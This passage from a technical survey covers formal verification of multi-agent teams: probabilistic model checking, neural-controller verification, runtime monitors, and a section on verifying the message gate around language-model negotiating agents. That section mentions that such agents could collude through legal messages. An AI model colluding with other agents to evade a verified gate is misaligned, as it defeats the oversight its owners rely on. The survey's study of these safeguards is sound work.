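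The method gave a more useful guarantee for a radio network with any number of transmitters and jammers. In each round, every transmitter and every jammer picks one of four channels. A transmission succeeds with probability 0.8, or 0.3 if its channel is jammed, and the receiver accepts at most one message per round. The table gives the highest possible probability that some messages have still not arrived when the rounds run out:

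| Messages | 25 rounds | 35 rounds | 45 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19.4% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 14 | 99.4% | 86.5% | 50.9% |

A simple calculation gives the same percentages as the chance of too few successes when there is one attempt per round and each succeeds with probability 0.3. The worst case therefore appears to be a single transmission per round on a jammed channel. The proof also establishes that no number of agents or order of moves can produce a worse result. The largest of these models had about 1.1 million states and took just under five minutes to build and check.

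### How many robots are enough?

In an earlier paper, *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2018), Lomuscio and Pirovano looked for a swarm size above which a requirement always holds. The question is decidable because the robots respond to which actions the others take but not to how many take them, as in the non-probabilistic work on emergence thresholds. The requirement must also have a deadline.

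In a large enough swarm, every action that some robot might take at a given step almost certainly occurs. Lomuscio and Pirovano therefore build a Markov chain in which all possible actions occur at every step, and compute the probability y that the requirement holds in it. Every large enough swarm satisfies the requirement with probability at least x if y > x. If y < x, there is no size above which every swarm does. If y = x, checking the smallest relevant team shows whether such a size exists.

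If y > x, the program then looks for a number of robots M large enough that yP > x, where P is the probability that M robots between them follow every possible path. P comes from a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect every item in a set.

They tested the method on an algorithm for covering a grid that wraps round at the edges. Each robot, or "ant", adds 1 to a counter in its cell and then moves to the neighbouring cell with the lowest count, breaking ties at random. Each move takes three steps of the model.

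| Grid | Deadline | Ants for 50% | Ants for 95% | Ants for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 7 steps | 20 | 38 | 51 |
| 5 × 5 | 13 steps | 85 | 145 | 183 |

The percentages are the probabilities of visiting every cell by the deadline. Each deadline is the shortest time in which an ant can reach the farthest cell. Fewer ants may be enough, since they can visit every cell without following every path. On a 10 × 10 grid, the program took four seconds to show that a large enough number of ants would visit every cell within 31 steps with probability at least 25%. It ran out of time computing such a number, because that requires listing all the paths.

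### When the probabilities are only estimates

All these calculations treat the probabilities as exact, although engineers usually estimate them from data. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, ask what a coalition can still guarantee if the estimates are slightly wrong and its members observe only part of the state. They use a probabilistic version of ATL, in which ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥0.8 ψ means coalition C has a strategy that ensures ψ with probability at least 0.8, whatever the other agents do.

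In one example, two companies use a river whose water quality is low, normal or high, and each either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated. When the quality is normal, it becomes high if both companies treat their wastewater. If only one does, the quality rises or falls with probability 0.5 each. One company alone can therefore guarantee a 0.5 probability of high quality at the next step. If every probability may be wrong by up to 0.05, it can guarantee only 0.45.

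Errors in estimated probabilities can weaken a guarantee less when the errors are linked. Suppose normal quality rises to high with probability 0.5 + x when one company treats its water, and high quality stays high with probability 0.75 − x, where x is an unknown number between 0 and 0.25. The company then gets high quality after two steps with probability at least (0.5 + x)(0.75 − x), which is never below 0.375. If the two probabilities could vary separately over the same ranges, both could be 0.5, and the guarantee would fall to 0.25.

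Verification remains undecidable when agents have unlimited memory, so Berthon and colleagues give each agent a fixed number of memory states. This is more flexible than remembering the last k observations. Suppose a robot sees a red or blue sign, drives down a corridor of unknown length and must choose the door of the same colour. Two memory states are enough to store the colour, but a robot that remembers only its last k observations forgets the sign if the corridor takes longer than k steps.

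| What may be wrong | Reaching a goal under every strategy | What a coalition can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Each probability, by up to ε | P | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number of shared parameters | NP ∩ co-NP | Σ₂P |
| Any number of shared parameters | ∀ℝ | Σ₃ℝ |

The middle column covers an MDP with full observation, and the last covers coalitions with partial observation and limited memory. A nondeterministic machine that gets instant answers to NP questions can solve problems in Σ₂P in polynomial time. Problems in ∀ℝ reduce to deciding whether a formula of polynomial inequalities holds for all real numbers, and Σ₃ℝ allows three alternating blocks of "there exist" and "for all". The entries are upper bounds, so faster algorithms may exist. The Σ₂P results also require the coalition's strategies to be deterministic.

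To check a simple coalition formula, the algorithm guesses one strategy and tests it against every permitted error. The paper's formal definition is weaker because it allows a different strategy for each possible set of true probabilities. Suppose action a succeeds with probability x and action b with probability 1 − x. Whatever x is, one of them succeeds at least half the time, but an agent that does not know x cannot tell which. A designer needs a single strategy that works for all the permitted values, which is what the algorithm tests. Berthon and colleagues did not implement their method or report any experiments.

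### Estimating a probability by simulation

Statistical model checking avoids building the state space. It simulates N independent runs and uses the share that satisfy the formula as an estimate of the probability. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this estimate is wrong by ε or more to

2 exp(−2Nε²).

For an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05, so N must be at least ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or 18,445 runs. This number doesn't depend on how many robots there are, although each run of a larger team takes longer to simulate. Raising the confidence to 99.9% roughly doubles the number of runs, but reducing the error to 0.001 multiplies it by 100.

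An error of 0.01 is too large to measure rare failures. If a team fails once in a million missions, 18,445 simulated missions have a 98% chance of containing no failures. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. PRISM avoids this problem with the bridge because the calculation is the same for every p.

Simulations also have to stop after a finite number of steps. With p = 0.001, the robots will eventually collide with probability 1, but there is about a 40% chance that none of 18,445 bridge simulations of 50 steps each contains a collision.

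Choices without probabilities are also a problem, since a simulator needs some rule for making them. If it tosses a fair coin each time the person driving robot 1 could enter the bridge, it will estimate the risk of a collision within 50 steps at about 81%. More runs make that estimate more precise, but they can't show that the true risk could be anywhere from 0 to 93%, depending on the driver's choices. The estimate can be much further from the worst case if a failure requires 20 particular yes-or-no choices in a row. Coin tosses produce that sequence about once in a million attempts, while an MDP model checker covers every possible sequence.

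## What can be proved about learned controllers and language-model agents?

Each method so far needs the local controller as a finite table, a short program or an explicit formula. Many engineers now use a trained neural network instead, which is a long series of weighted sums whose weights come from a training program. MCMAS requires a list of the permitted actions for each local state, but a drone that measures distance and speed as real numbers has infinitely many local states, so nobody can write that list. Testing a grid of sample inputs is not enough either, because the network's output may switch from "climb" to "descend" between two grid points.

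If a network has finitely many possible inputs, a model checker can easily handle it by running it once for each reachable local state, recording the action, and continuing as before. For example, if two trained robots each observe only their own place and the turn marker at the bridge, each has four possible inputs, so four runs of each network are enough, however large the networks are.

### From a network to linear constraints

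For real-valued inputs, most exact methods rely on a common building block called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). It takes a number z and returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Everything else in such a network is a weighted sum, so the network is linear once we know which ReLUs are on. A binary variable δ can record this for each ReLU. If z always lies between −M and M, then y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to four linear constraints:

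y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ Mδ,  y ≤ z + M(1 − δ).

When δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints give y = z, and the first then gives z ≥ 0. When δ = 0, the first and third give y = 0, and the second then gives z ≤ 0. Linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers form a mixed-integer linear program, and standard solvers can determine whether it has a solution.

To find out whether the team can reach a bad state within k steps, the checker copies the constraints for each step and adds the bad state as a further constraint. Suppose one robot follows another along a corridor, and the gap x between them starts at 3 to 5 metres. At each step the follower's controller closes the gap by ½ ReLU(x − 2), and the leader may roll back by up to half a metre:

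xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ½ ReLU(xₜ − 2) − wₜ,  where 0 ≤ wₜ ≤ ½.

A gap of 0.9 metres or less counts as unsafe. The smallest possible gaps after one, two, three and four steps are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 metres. The program therefore has no solution for up to three steps, which proves that the robots are safe for that long. It does have a solution for four steps, which is a counterexample in which the robots start 3 metres apart and the leader rolls back half a metre at every step.

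### Why the number of steps has to be limited

*Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) proves that the same question is undecidable without a limit on the number of steps, because a single real number can store a counter of any size. If x = 2⁻ᶜ represents the counter value c, halving x adds one to the counter and doubling x subtracts one. To test for zero, the network computes ReLU(2x − 1), which is 1 if the counter is zero and 0 otherwise. Two such numbers are enough to simulate any two-counter program, so the question is undecidable for the same reason as it was for swarms of unknown size.

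Real controllers store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states. This is little help in practice, because 16 numbers of 32 bits each have 2⁵¹² possible combinations.

### Two aircraft with neural advisers

VenMAS is a tool for verifying teams of agents that perceive the world through a neural network but choose their actions by ordinary rules. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) tests it on two aircraft dangerously close to each other, each with its own collision-avoidance system. Every second, each system issues one of nine advisories, and the pilot responds with one of two accelerations. Each system has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each network has seven hidden layers of 45 ReLUs.

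Running one network per aircraft takes 630 ReLUs for every second of flight. The pilots' choices add to the work, because four joint actions per step give 1,024 possible sequences over five steps.

One of the properties was that the first pilot has a strategy for getting the aircraft more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds. The first aircraft starts out descending and the second climbing. The table shows the fastest time among VenMAS's three ways of setting up the programs, with a limit of one hour:

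| Steps | Second aircraft 30 ft below | 10 ft above | 50 ft above | 90 ft above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s | 0.05 s | 0.04 s |
| 2 | 0.53 s | 3.2 s | 0.16 s | 0.16 s |
| 3 | 59 s | 994 s | 0.67 s | 0.85 s |
| 4 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 3.2 s | 3.4 s |
| 5 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 9.6 s | 9.2 s |

Some starting positions are hundreds of times harder than others, even though the networks and the number of aircraft are the same throughout. Each starting altitude covers a range of only 4 feet, and the other starting values are fixed.

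The strategies in VenMAS also don't have to be uniform. A positive answer may therefore depend on information unavailable to the pilot, whose local state contains only the climb rate and the last advisory.

### Controllers with memory

Unlike the networks in VenMAS, a recurrent network has memory, because it carries some numbers over from one step to the next. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) verifies teams of agents with recurrent networks against LTL formulas over real-valued states. Its tool first runs a quick calculation with intervals and solves the exact program only if that fails.

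One of their examples shows what the intervals miss. A small network has two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and a memory z that starts at 0 and changes at each step to

ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z).

The first inner ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic allows z to grow by 1 at each step. After three steps it can prove only that z ≤ 3. But x₂ − x₁ is never larger than x₁ + x₂, so z stays at 0. The exact program proves this because it encodes how the two ReLUs depend on the same inputs. The intervals still help make that program smaller, because they show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative and the second ReLU therefore doesn't need a binary variable.

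The condition "z = 0" is also an invariant, and it proves z ≤ 2 for any number of steps. Hosseini and colleagues' tool searches automatically for invariants and, to refute "eventually" properties, for a loop that never reaches the goal. Both searches can end without an answer because the general problem is undecidable.

On the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the tool proved in 5 to 12 seconds that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps the pole up forever. For a network with one layer of 32 units, two of the four checks timed out after 10,000 seconds. These proofs apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's physics.

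The multi-agent test was smaller, with two or four agents that had to spread out over the same number of landmarks. Each agent was controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of 8 units. Hosseini and colleagues checked formulas with time limits of up to nine steps, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the limit. One formula states that the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and the other states that it keeps returning to one. According to the printed results, the agent stays but does not keep returning, which is impossible because staying implies returning within these time limits. The paper's text and its formulas list the two properties in opposite orders, so the labels are probably swapped. If so, the agent keeps returning to a landmark but does not always stay there.

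The paper describes the method as up to ten times faster than earlier ones. On a lunar-landing task with a single agent and two recurrent layers of 32 units, an older method timed out at six steps. At ten steps, the new method was about four times faster than the exact program without interval bounds, taking 396 to 553 seconds compared with 1,392 to 2,241 seconds.

### A colony that needs a guard

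These two tools work only when the number of agents is known. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) removes this restriction by adding neural perception to the parameterised method that replaces most of the team with the set of local states its members occupy. As in the work on emergence thresholds, agents cannot respond to how many others take an action. The method handles only formulas that cover a limited number of steps, and it is sound and complete for them.

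Their example is a colony that needs guarding. Guarding costs an agent 1 unit of health and resting restores 1, but if nobody guards, every agent loses 2. An agent with no health left dies. A network reads the agent's health and returns whether the agent volunteers. A volunteer may guard or rest, while the others can only rest. Suppose two agents start at health 2 and volunteer whenever their health is at least 2:

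| First step | Health afterwards | Second step | Health afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both guard | 1 and 1 | both have to rest | both dead |
| One guards | 1 and 3 | the healthier one guards | 2 and 2 |
| Both rest | both dead | – | – |

The agents can survive forever by taking turns. If both do their duty at once, they are dead after two steps.

For the experiment, Kouvaros and colleagues made the game harsher. Guarding cost 2, resting restored 1, an unguarded colony lost 3, and agents started at health 3 with a maximum of 4. They trained the network by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) in games with four agents. It had two hidden layers of four ReLUs. They then used VenMAS to check whether some run leaves at least two agents alive after k steps:

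| | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest team with such a run | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Time to check 2 agents | 0.09 s | 1.5 s | 5.5 s | 61 s |
| Time to check 3 agents | 0.13 s | 0.30 s | 0.52 s | 133 s |
| Time to check 6 agents | 5.1 s | 18 s | over 1 h | over 1 h |

These team sizes are emergence thresholds, so every larger team has such a run too, and the slow check of six agents is unnecessary.

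Three agents can rotate indefinitely if the network makes them volunteer at health 3 and 4, because an agent breaks even when it guards once and rests twice. With only two agents, each has at most 2 units of health after two steps. At the third step, guarding kills the guard, and leaving the colony unguarded kills both agents.

The threshold of three shows only that the colony can survive. Kouvaros and colleagues also checked the stronger property that at least two, or at least three, agents survive on every run. This property failed after one step, because the rules allow all the volunteers to rest. The check took 0.66 seconds for two agents and one step, and 37 minutes for three agents and five steps.

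### Learned barrier functions

Robots with complicated dynamics may be unable to brake in time even when they are still far apart, and a suitable barrier function is hard to write by hand, but a neural network can learn one. Researchers have used learned barrier functions with much larger teams, although the safety guarantee depends on a condition that training does not prove.

Eappen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion*, use a graph control barrier function h, whose inputs are the states of an agent and of the neighbours within its sensor range. The function must be zero or positive only in safe states, and the agents' controllers must ensure that

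dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This is the continuous-time version of the condition on hand-written barrier functions, and it likewise keeps h from falling below zero, so the agents never collide. Because h depends only on an agent's neighbourhood, the same function can serve teams of different sizes.

The theorem requires this inequality in every safe state, but training only reduces violations in the states it samples. Proving the inequality for a given network would mean searching all possible neighbourhoods for a violation, which is again a hard verification problem. The controller also enforces the inequality only when it takes a reading.

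In Eappen and colleagues' system, a central planner gives each robot a sequence of goals in about a second, and the robot's own controller uses the learned barrier function to avoid the others. They say the approach scales to at least 32 agents, and they demonstrated it on 10 wheeled robots. They also report that more varied plans significantly reduce violations such as collisions. This result is experimental, and it implies that the learned function does not rule out collisions on its own.

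### Language-model agents

A language model is also a neural network, but it has billions of weights, takes text as input and uses operations that are not piecewise linear. The exact methods above struggle with a few hundred ReLUs and a handful of steps. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) reports that solver-based methods fail to scale to large networks and high-dimensional inputs. This also rules out most controllers that take camera images as input.

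For agents built on language models, engineers can instead verify the software around the model. This includes the message protocol (who may send what, and when), the permissions (which files, accounts and tools an agent may use) and the workflow code that passes results from one agent to the next. The proof treats the model as a component that may output anything, so it does not cover the model's reasoning.

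Suppose two language-model agents negotiate the price of a bicycle. All their messages go through a program called the gate, which follows three rules:

- The agents take turns, and a minute of silence counts as a message.
- An acceptance takes effect only if the other agent's offer is on the table and is at most £100.
- The gate discards messages that break the rules, but still counts them, and closes the talks after ten messages.

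With whole-pound offers of up to £200, the gate has at most 13,266 states: 201 values for the current offer (including none), two possible senders, 11 message counts, and talks that are open, agreed or closed. A model checker can search all of these while letting each agent send any message at any turn. It can prove G(agreed → price ≤ 100) and F(agreed ∨ closed). It cannot prove F agreed, because the agents might reject every offer. The proof also does not show that £100 was a good price, or that the buyer's agent has no other way to spend money.

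### Checking negotiations as they happen

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, August 2026) studied a real version of this arrangement using two widely used standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find each other, delegate tasks and negotiate. The standards specify how messages travel but don't guarantee a sensible outcome.

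Albayaydh and Zhao wrote the rules of bargaining and auctions as constraints on A2A messages. A program between the agents checks each message against these constraints and repairs it if necessary before the other agent receives it. They describe this as much lighter than model checking, because the program checks individual messages at runtime rather than proving properties of the full state space.

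They compared free conversation, a structured protocol, and a structured protocol with these checks, using two language models and 30 trials per condition. In free conversation, the agents reached a deal in about 97% of trials with one model and 93.3% with the other. With a structured protocol, both figures rose to 100%, a difference of one failed negotiation for the first model and two for the second. An earlier count showed a much larger gap, partly because of an error in the program that detected agreements. Thirty successes out of 30 are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Adding the runtime checks made the outcomes less variable for both models.

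The auction experiment is more revealing. In the simplest auction of this kind, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth £10 to a bidder and the best rival bid is £7. Any bid above £7 wins the item for £7, and any bid below £7 misses a £3 profit. Bidding above £10 changes the outcome only if the best rival bid is also above £10, and the bidder then wins but pays more than the item is worth to them. Therefore, no bid can do better than bidding the item's true value, which is a theorem about the auction's rules.

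In 30 auctions per model, the item always went to the right bidder. One model bid its exact value every time. The other usually bid close to its value but matched it exactly in only one of 30 trials. A third experiment, in which three agents had to divide goods fairly, succeeded in only 4.2% of trials and gave no usable results.

### Does this count as verifying the agents?

A proof about the gate is arguably a proof about the agent, because the definition of an agent doesn't require the language model to be the whole agent. If the agent is the model together with its gate, a proof about everything the gate lets through covers every action the agent can take. Formal verification has long left parts of an agent's behaviour open in this way. VenMAS, for example, lets the pilot choose freely between accelerations and doesn't model the pilot's thinking. A proof that allows any output from the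 model also remains valid when the owner replaces the model with a newer one.

However, the proof would be just as valid if a random text generator replaced the model, so it does not show that the agent negotiates competently, which is presumably what the owner wants from a language model. The auction has the same gap, since the theorem was true for both models but only one of them bid accordingly. Two agents could also collude using only legal messages, for instance by always settling on exactly £100, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* says that collusion is one of the failures verification has to catch.

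Runtime checks like Albayaydh and Zhao's are weaker evidence than a model-checked gate, because they examine only the messages that agents actually send. But even a full proof of the gate supports only claims about the gate, so the owner of the bicycle system could truthfully advertise that its spending limit is verified, but not that its negotiators are.

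## Can a team be checked while it runs?

Runtime verification checks one run of the real team as it happens, whereas a model checker examines every run of a model before the team starts work. A program called a monitor reads the events one by one and reports a verdict after each: "satisfied", "violated" or "not yet known". Because the monitor follows a single run, it avoids state explosion, and it can watch components that nobody has modelled, such as large neural networks. But it can find only the violations that occur in that run.

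"Satisfied" means that every infinite continuation of the events so far satisfies the formula, and "violated" means that none does, so neither verdict ever changes. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) calls a monitor sound if its verdicts have this meaning. It proves that a sound monitor cannot reach both verdicts on the same timestamped events.

*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) describes the standard way to build a monitor for a formula φ. The monitor feeds each event to two finite automata. One accepts the finite runs that can still be extended to satisfy φ, and the other accepts those that can still be extended to violate it. The verdict is "not yet known" until one automaton stops accepting, at which point it is certain whether φ is satisfied or violated.

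### What a finite run can settle

A formula is monitorable if every finite run has some continuation that leads to a definite verdict. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) explains that this includes all safety properties and all co-safety properties, which a finite run can confirm. "Robot 2 crosses the bridge infinitely often" is not monitorable. A finite run cannot refute it, because it is a liveness property, or confirm it, because the robot might cross many times and then never again.

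| Formula | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬(B1 ∧ B2): the robots never meet | no | yes |
| F B2: robot 2 crosses at least once | yes | no |
| W2 U B1: robot 2 waits until robot 1 is on the bridge | yes | yes |
| GF B2: robot 2 crosses infinitely often | no | no |

Some formulas can become impossible to settle partway through a run. For example, X B1 ∨ GF B1 is satisfied if robot 1 is on the bridge at the second position of the run. If it is not, only the "infinitely often" part, GF B1, is left, and the monitor will report "not yet known" forever.

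A monitorable formula may also never get a verdict. If the robots never meet, a monitor for G ¬(B1 ∧ B2) outputs "not yet known" for as long as it runs. This output does not prove that the robots will never meet.

Engineers can make a liveness requirement monitorable by adding a deadline. For example, "Robot 2 crosses at least once in every 10 steps" is a safety property, so a monitor can detect a violation after 10 steps without a crossing.

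### Rewriting the formula

Another kind of monitor works directly on the formula. After each event, it replaces the formula with whatever the rest of the run still has to satisfy. This is called formula progression, and the rules are short:

- An atomic proposition becomes "true" if it holds now, and "false" otherwise.
- X φ becomes φ.
- G φ becomes φ′ ∧ G φ, where φ′ is the result of progressing φ.
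- F φ becomes φ′ ∨ F φ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ φ U ψ).

The signs ¬, ∧ and ∨ stay in place, and the rules apply to the parts of the formula that these signs negate or join. If only robot 1 is on the bridge, G ¬(B1 ∧ B2) becomes ¬(true ∧ false) ∧ G ¬(B1 ∧ B2), which simplifies to the original formula. If both robots are on the bridge, the first part becomes ¬(true ∧ true), which is false, so the whole formula is false and the monitor reports a violation.

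### One monitor for each robot

These rules require the monitor to observe every proposition. In *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, Bauer and Falcone (2011) adapted them to teams in which each component has its own monitor and no monitor observes all the propositions. The monitors share a synchronous bus, so a message sent in one step arrives in the next.

The main change is to the rule for atomic propositions. If p belongs to another component, the monitor cannot treat it as false. It replaces p with Y p, meaning "p held one step ago", because a step will have passed by the time another monitor reads the formula. It then sends the whole formula to a monitor that can observe p, and has none of its own until another monitor sends it one. The receiving monitor looks up p in its record of recent events. If the formula contains other past propositions that this monitor can't observe, it adds another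 Y to each of them and passes the formula on.

Suppose the two robots at the bridge follow rule 1, "enter if the bridge looks empty". Monitor 1 sees only B1 and monitor 2 sees only B2. In the table, φ stands for G ¬(B1 ∧ B2).

| Step | Global state | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (W,W) | keeps φ | keeps φ |
| 1 | (B,B) | sends ¬Y B2 ∧ φ | sends ¬Y B1 ∧ φ |
| 2 | (W,W) | finds that B1 held at step 1: violated | finds that B2 held at step 1: violated |

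The verdict arrives one step after the robots meet, when in this model both have already left the bridge.

With the turn marker, monitor 1 sends a message when robot 1 crosses at step 1, and monitor 2 sends one when robot 2 crosses at step 3. That is one message every two steps, compared with four if both monitors reported every event to a central monitor.

The delay can be longer in larger teams. Suppose three robots must all be ready at the same time at least once, and this first happens at step 1. Monitor 3 detects that robot 3 is ready and sends the rest of the obligation to monitor 1. At step 2, monitor 1 confirms that robot 1 was ready and passes the remainder to monitor 2. At step 3, monitor 2 confirms that robot 2 was ready two steps earlier and reaches the verdict.

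Bauer and Falcone proved that any verdict a local monitor reaches is correct for the whole team. They also proved that a team with n monitors reaches every verdict a central monitor would, at most n steps later. Each monitor therefore has to store only the last n events.

### Messages and delay

Bauer and Falcone compared the two arrangements in a simulation with three components. Each row below shows an average over 1,000 formulas. The last three rows use common specification patterns: "always", "never", and "these events always lead to those events, in order".

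| Formulas | Messages: central | Messages: decentralised | Steps to verdict: central | Steps to verdict: decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, smallest | 4.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Random, largest | 35.4 | 9.9 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| Always | 291 | 11 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Never | 469 | 38 | 156.2 | 156.7 |
| Response chain | 1,744 | 378 | 581.2 | 581.5 |

The decentralised monitors needed about a quarter as many messages as the central monitor for random formulas, and 4% as many for "always". Their verdicts came less than one step later on average. The real difference may be smaller, because the simulation gave the central monitor the components' merged events immediately. On the bus, those events would have taken a step to arrive.

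However, comparing the number of messages favours the decentralised method because it ignores their size. A central monitor receives single events, whereas the local monitors exchange whole formulas, which can grow as the run continues. The program simplifies the formulas at every step to limit this growth. Results from three components also give little indication of the delay in a large team, since the bound on the delay grows with the number of monitors.

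### Events that no monitor sees

Passing on an obligation works only if some monitor can observe the missing proposition. Ferrando and Malvone study what happens when none can. Their example is a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. At the first barrel, it finds a cut and gamma radiation. At the second, it finds gamma radiation again and aborts the mission. The monitor receives no information about the cut or the radiation.

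An ordinary monitor treats missing propositions as false, so here it gives two definite but wrong verdicts. It reports "satisfied" for "at some point the rover finds no cut in a barrel and goes on to the next", although the barrel had a cut. It reports "violated" for "the rover never aborts the mission without gamma radiation", although there was radiation.

Ferrando and Malvone's monitor records whether each proposition is known to be true, known to be false, or neither. If it cannot distinguish a cut from a rust stain, it assigns a value only when both are present or both are absent. Besides "satisfied" and "violated", it can return "undefined" and weaker verdicts such as "unknown, but it will never be violated from the monitor's point of view". They proved that whenever it returns "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with full information would return the same verdict. However, it reaches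 definite verdicts less often than a monitor with full information.

A model of the system can make up for some missing observations. Suppose a robot's motor develops a fault that no sensor detects, but every faulty robot eventually stops and no healthy robot does. A monitor that sees the robot stop can then infer the fault. Bollig writes the requirement that this always works as

G(fault → F K P fault),

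where P means "at some time in the past" and K means "the monitor knows that". A model checker can test this formula before the team is deployed. The formula does not limit the delay, though. If a faulty robot can run normally for any length of time before it stops, the monitor will eventually detect every fault, but no deadline holds for all of them.

*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) similarly uses assumptions about the system to monitor properties with time limits. Its monitors can give definite verdicts about events they never observed, but those verdicts are only as reliable as the assumptions.

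### Different clocks and lost messages

Bauer and Falcone's proofs also depend on the synchronous bus. Cars and aircraft often have one, but separate robots usually have their own clocks and communicate by radio.

Suppose each robot records times by its own clock, and the clocks may differ by up to 0.2 seconds. If robot 1 records leaving the bridge at 10.0 seconds and robot 2 records entering at 10.1 seconds, robot 2 may have entered 0.1 seconds before robot 1 left, or 0.3 seconds after. The correct verdict is "not yet known", and later events may never settle it. To get a definite verdict, the robots must leave a gap of more than 0.2 seconds between crossings.

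*Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (2024) handles systems whose clocks differ by no more than a known amount. A central monitor represents all the behaviours that fit the recorded times, using an approximation that is faster but less accurate than an exact method. *Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2024) doesn't require a shared clock, and its monitors exchange information asynchronously.

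A lost message can disable Bauer and Falcone's monitors without any warning. Suppose the robots use the turn marker, and the message that monitor 2 sends at step 3 never arrives. Monitor 1 gave up its formula at step 1, and monitor 2 has just given up its own. Neither checks anything from then on, so both report "not yet known" forever, just as they would for a correct team. Each monitor could prevent this by keeping a copy of its formula until the other acknowledges receiving it, but this would require more messages. *Decentralized Stream Runtime Verification for Timed Asynchronous Networks* (2023) notes that network failures can take several monitoring cycles to repair. It gives conditions on the network and the specification under which monitors need only a bounded amount of memory, however long the run lasts.

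### ROSMonitoring

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages. Some messages travel on named channels called topics, and others are requests to a service, where the sender waits for a reply. Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *ROSMonitoring 2.0*, present a tool that places monitors between the nodes. Each monitor intercepts messages and passes them to an oracle, a separate program that checks them against the specification. The monitor can record the messages for later analysis, publish a warning when it finds a violation, or block the offending message. (Runtime checks on language-model agents intercept messages in much the same way.)

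The test system came from a firefighting drone. One node reports the battery level, another converts it to a status (healthy, warning or critical), and a third sets warning lights. The first requirement is that each status must match the battery reading it is based on. The second is that a status must follow each accepted reading within 100 time steps. Because the second requirement has a deadline, a monitor can detect when it is violated.

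Messages on different topics often arrive out of order. If a status reaches the monitor before its battery reading, the order looks like a violation. This caused frequent false alarms in every run. The new version of the monitor sorts messages by the time the nodes sent them, and it made no mistakes in the tests.

To sort the messages, the monitor holds them until at least one is waiting from every source, then releases the earliest. A source that rarely sends messages therefore delays those from all the others. In the test, the system requested a change of lights at the start and did not request another until the battery reached 40%, at about the 60th reading. At 25 readings a second, some messages waited over two seconds. If a message is lost, the wait may never end. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues plan to add timeouts, but note that a timeout could put messages out of order if they are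 late rather than lost.

The monitor can also create a deadlock. If it holds back a message that a node needs before sending its own, the monitor and the node wait for each other forever. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues avoided this by redesigning how the test system's nodes communicate. They recommend sorting for safety-critical systems where speed is not the main concern.

### Verifying again after a change

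The monitors described so far check a run against a fixed specification. In *Towards a Hierarchical-Control Architecture for Distributed Autonomous Systems*, Calinescu and Yonbawi (2018) propose that the team also repeat part of its formal verification while it runs. Verifying the whole team after every change would take too long, so each robot verifies only a small model of itself.

The scheme has two levels, both built on a common kind of control loop. Arcaini, Riccobene and Scandurra (2017), in *Formal design and verification of self-adaptive systems with decentralized control*, describe its four stages: monitor the system, analyse whether it needs to change, plan the change, and execute it. At the lower level, each robot uses such a loop to carry out its own tasks. At the upper level, every robot runs a copy of a loop that divides the team's goals:

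1. Each robot verifies its own model to work out which tasks it could take on and at what cost, such as which parts of a search area it could cover and how much energy it would use.
2. The robots exchange summaries of the results.
3. They divide the work so that together they achieve the team's goals, for instance by assigning every part of the area to at least one robot.
4. If a robot can no longer carry out its share, it reports this and the team divides the work again.

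Cautious assumptions reduce how often a team has to replan. Suppose a robot has 132 units of energy and normally uses 10 to search one cell. If it allows for 20% extra, it plans on 12 units per cell and takes on 11 cells. If it allows for only 10% extra, it plans on 11 units per cell and takes on 12 cells. If rough ground then raises the actual use to 11.5 units per cell, searching 11 cells takes 126.5 units and the robot finishes, but searching 12 would take 138, so the team would have to replan.

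Calinescu and Yonbawi built a prototype with three small robots that used probabilistic model checking to predict energy use, but their paper gives no measurements. Control loops in one system can also work against each other, for instance if one slows a robot down to save energy while another speeds it up to meet a deadline. Arcaini and colleagues check models of the loops for such conflicts before deployment.

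### Acting in time

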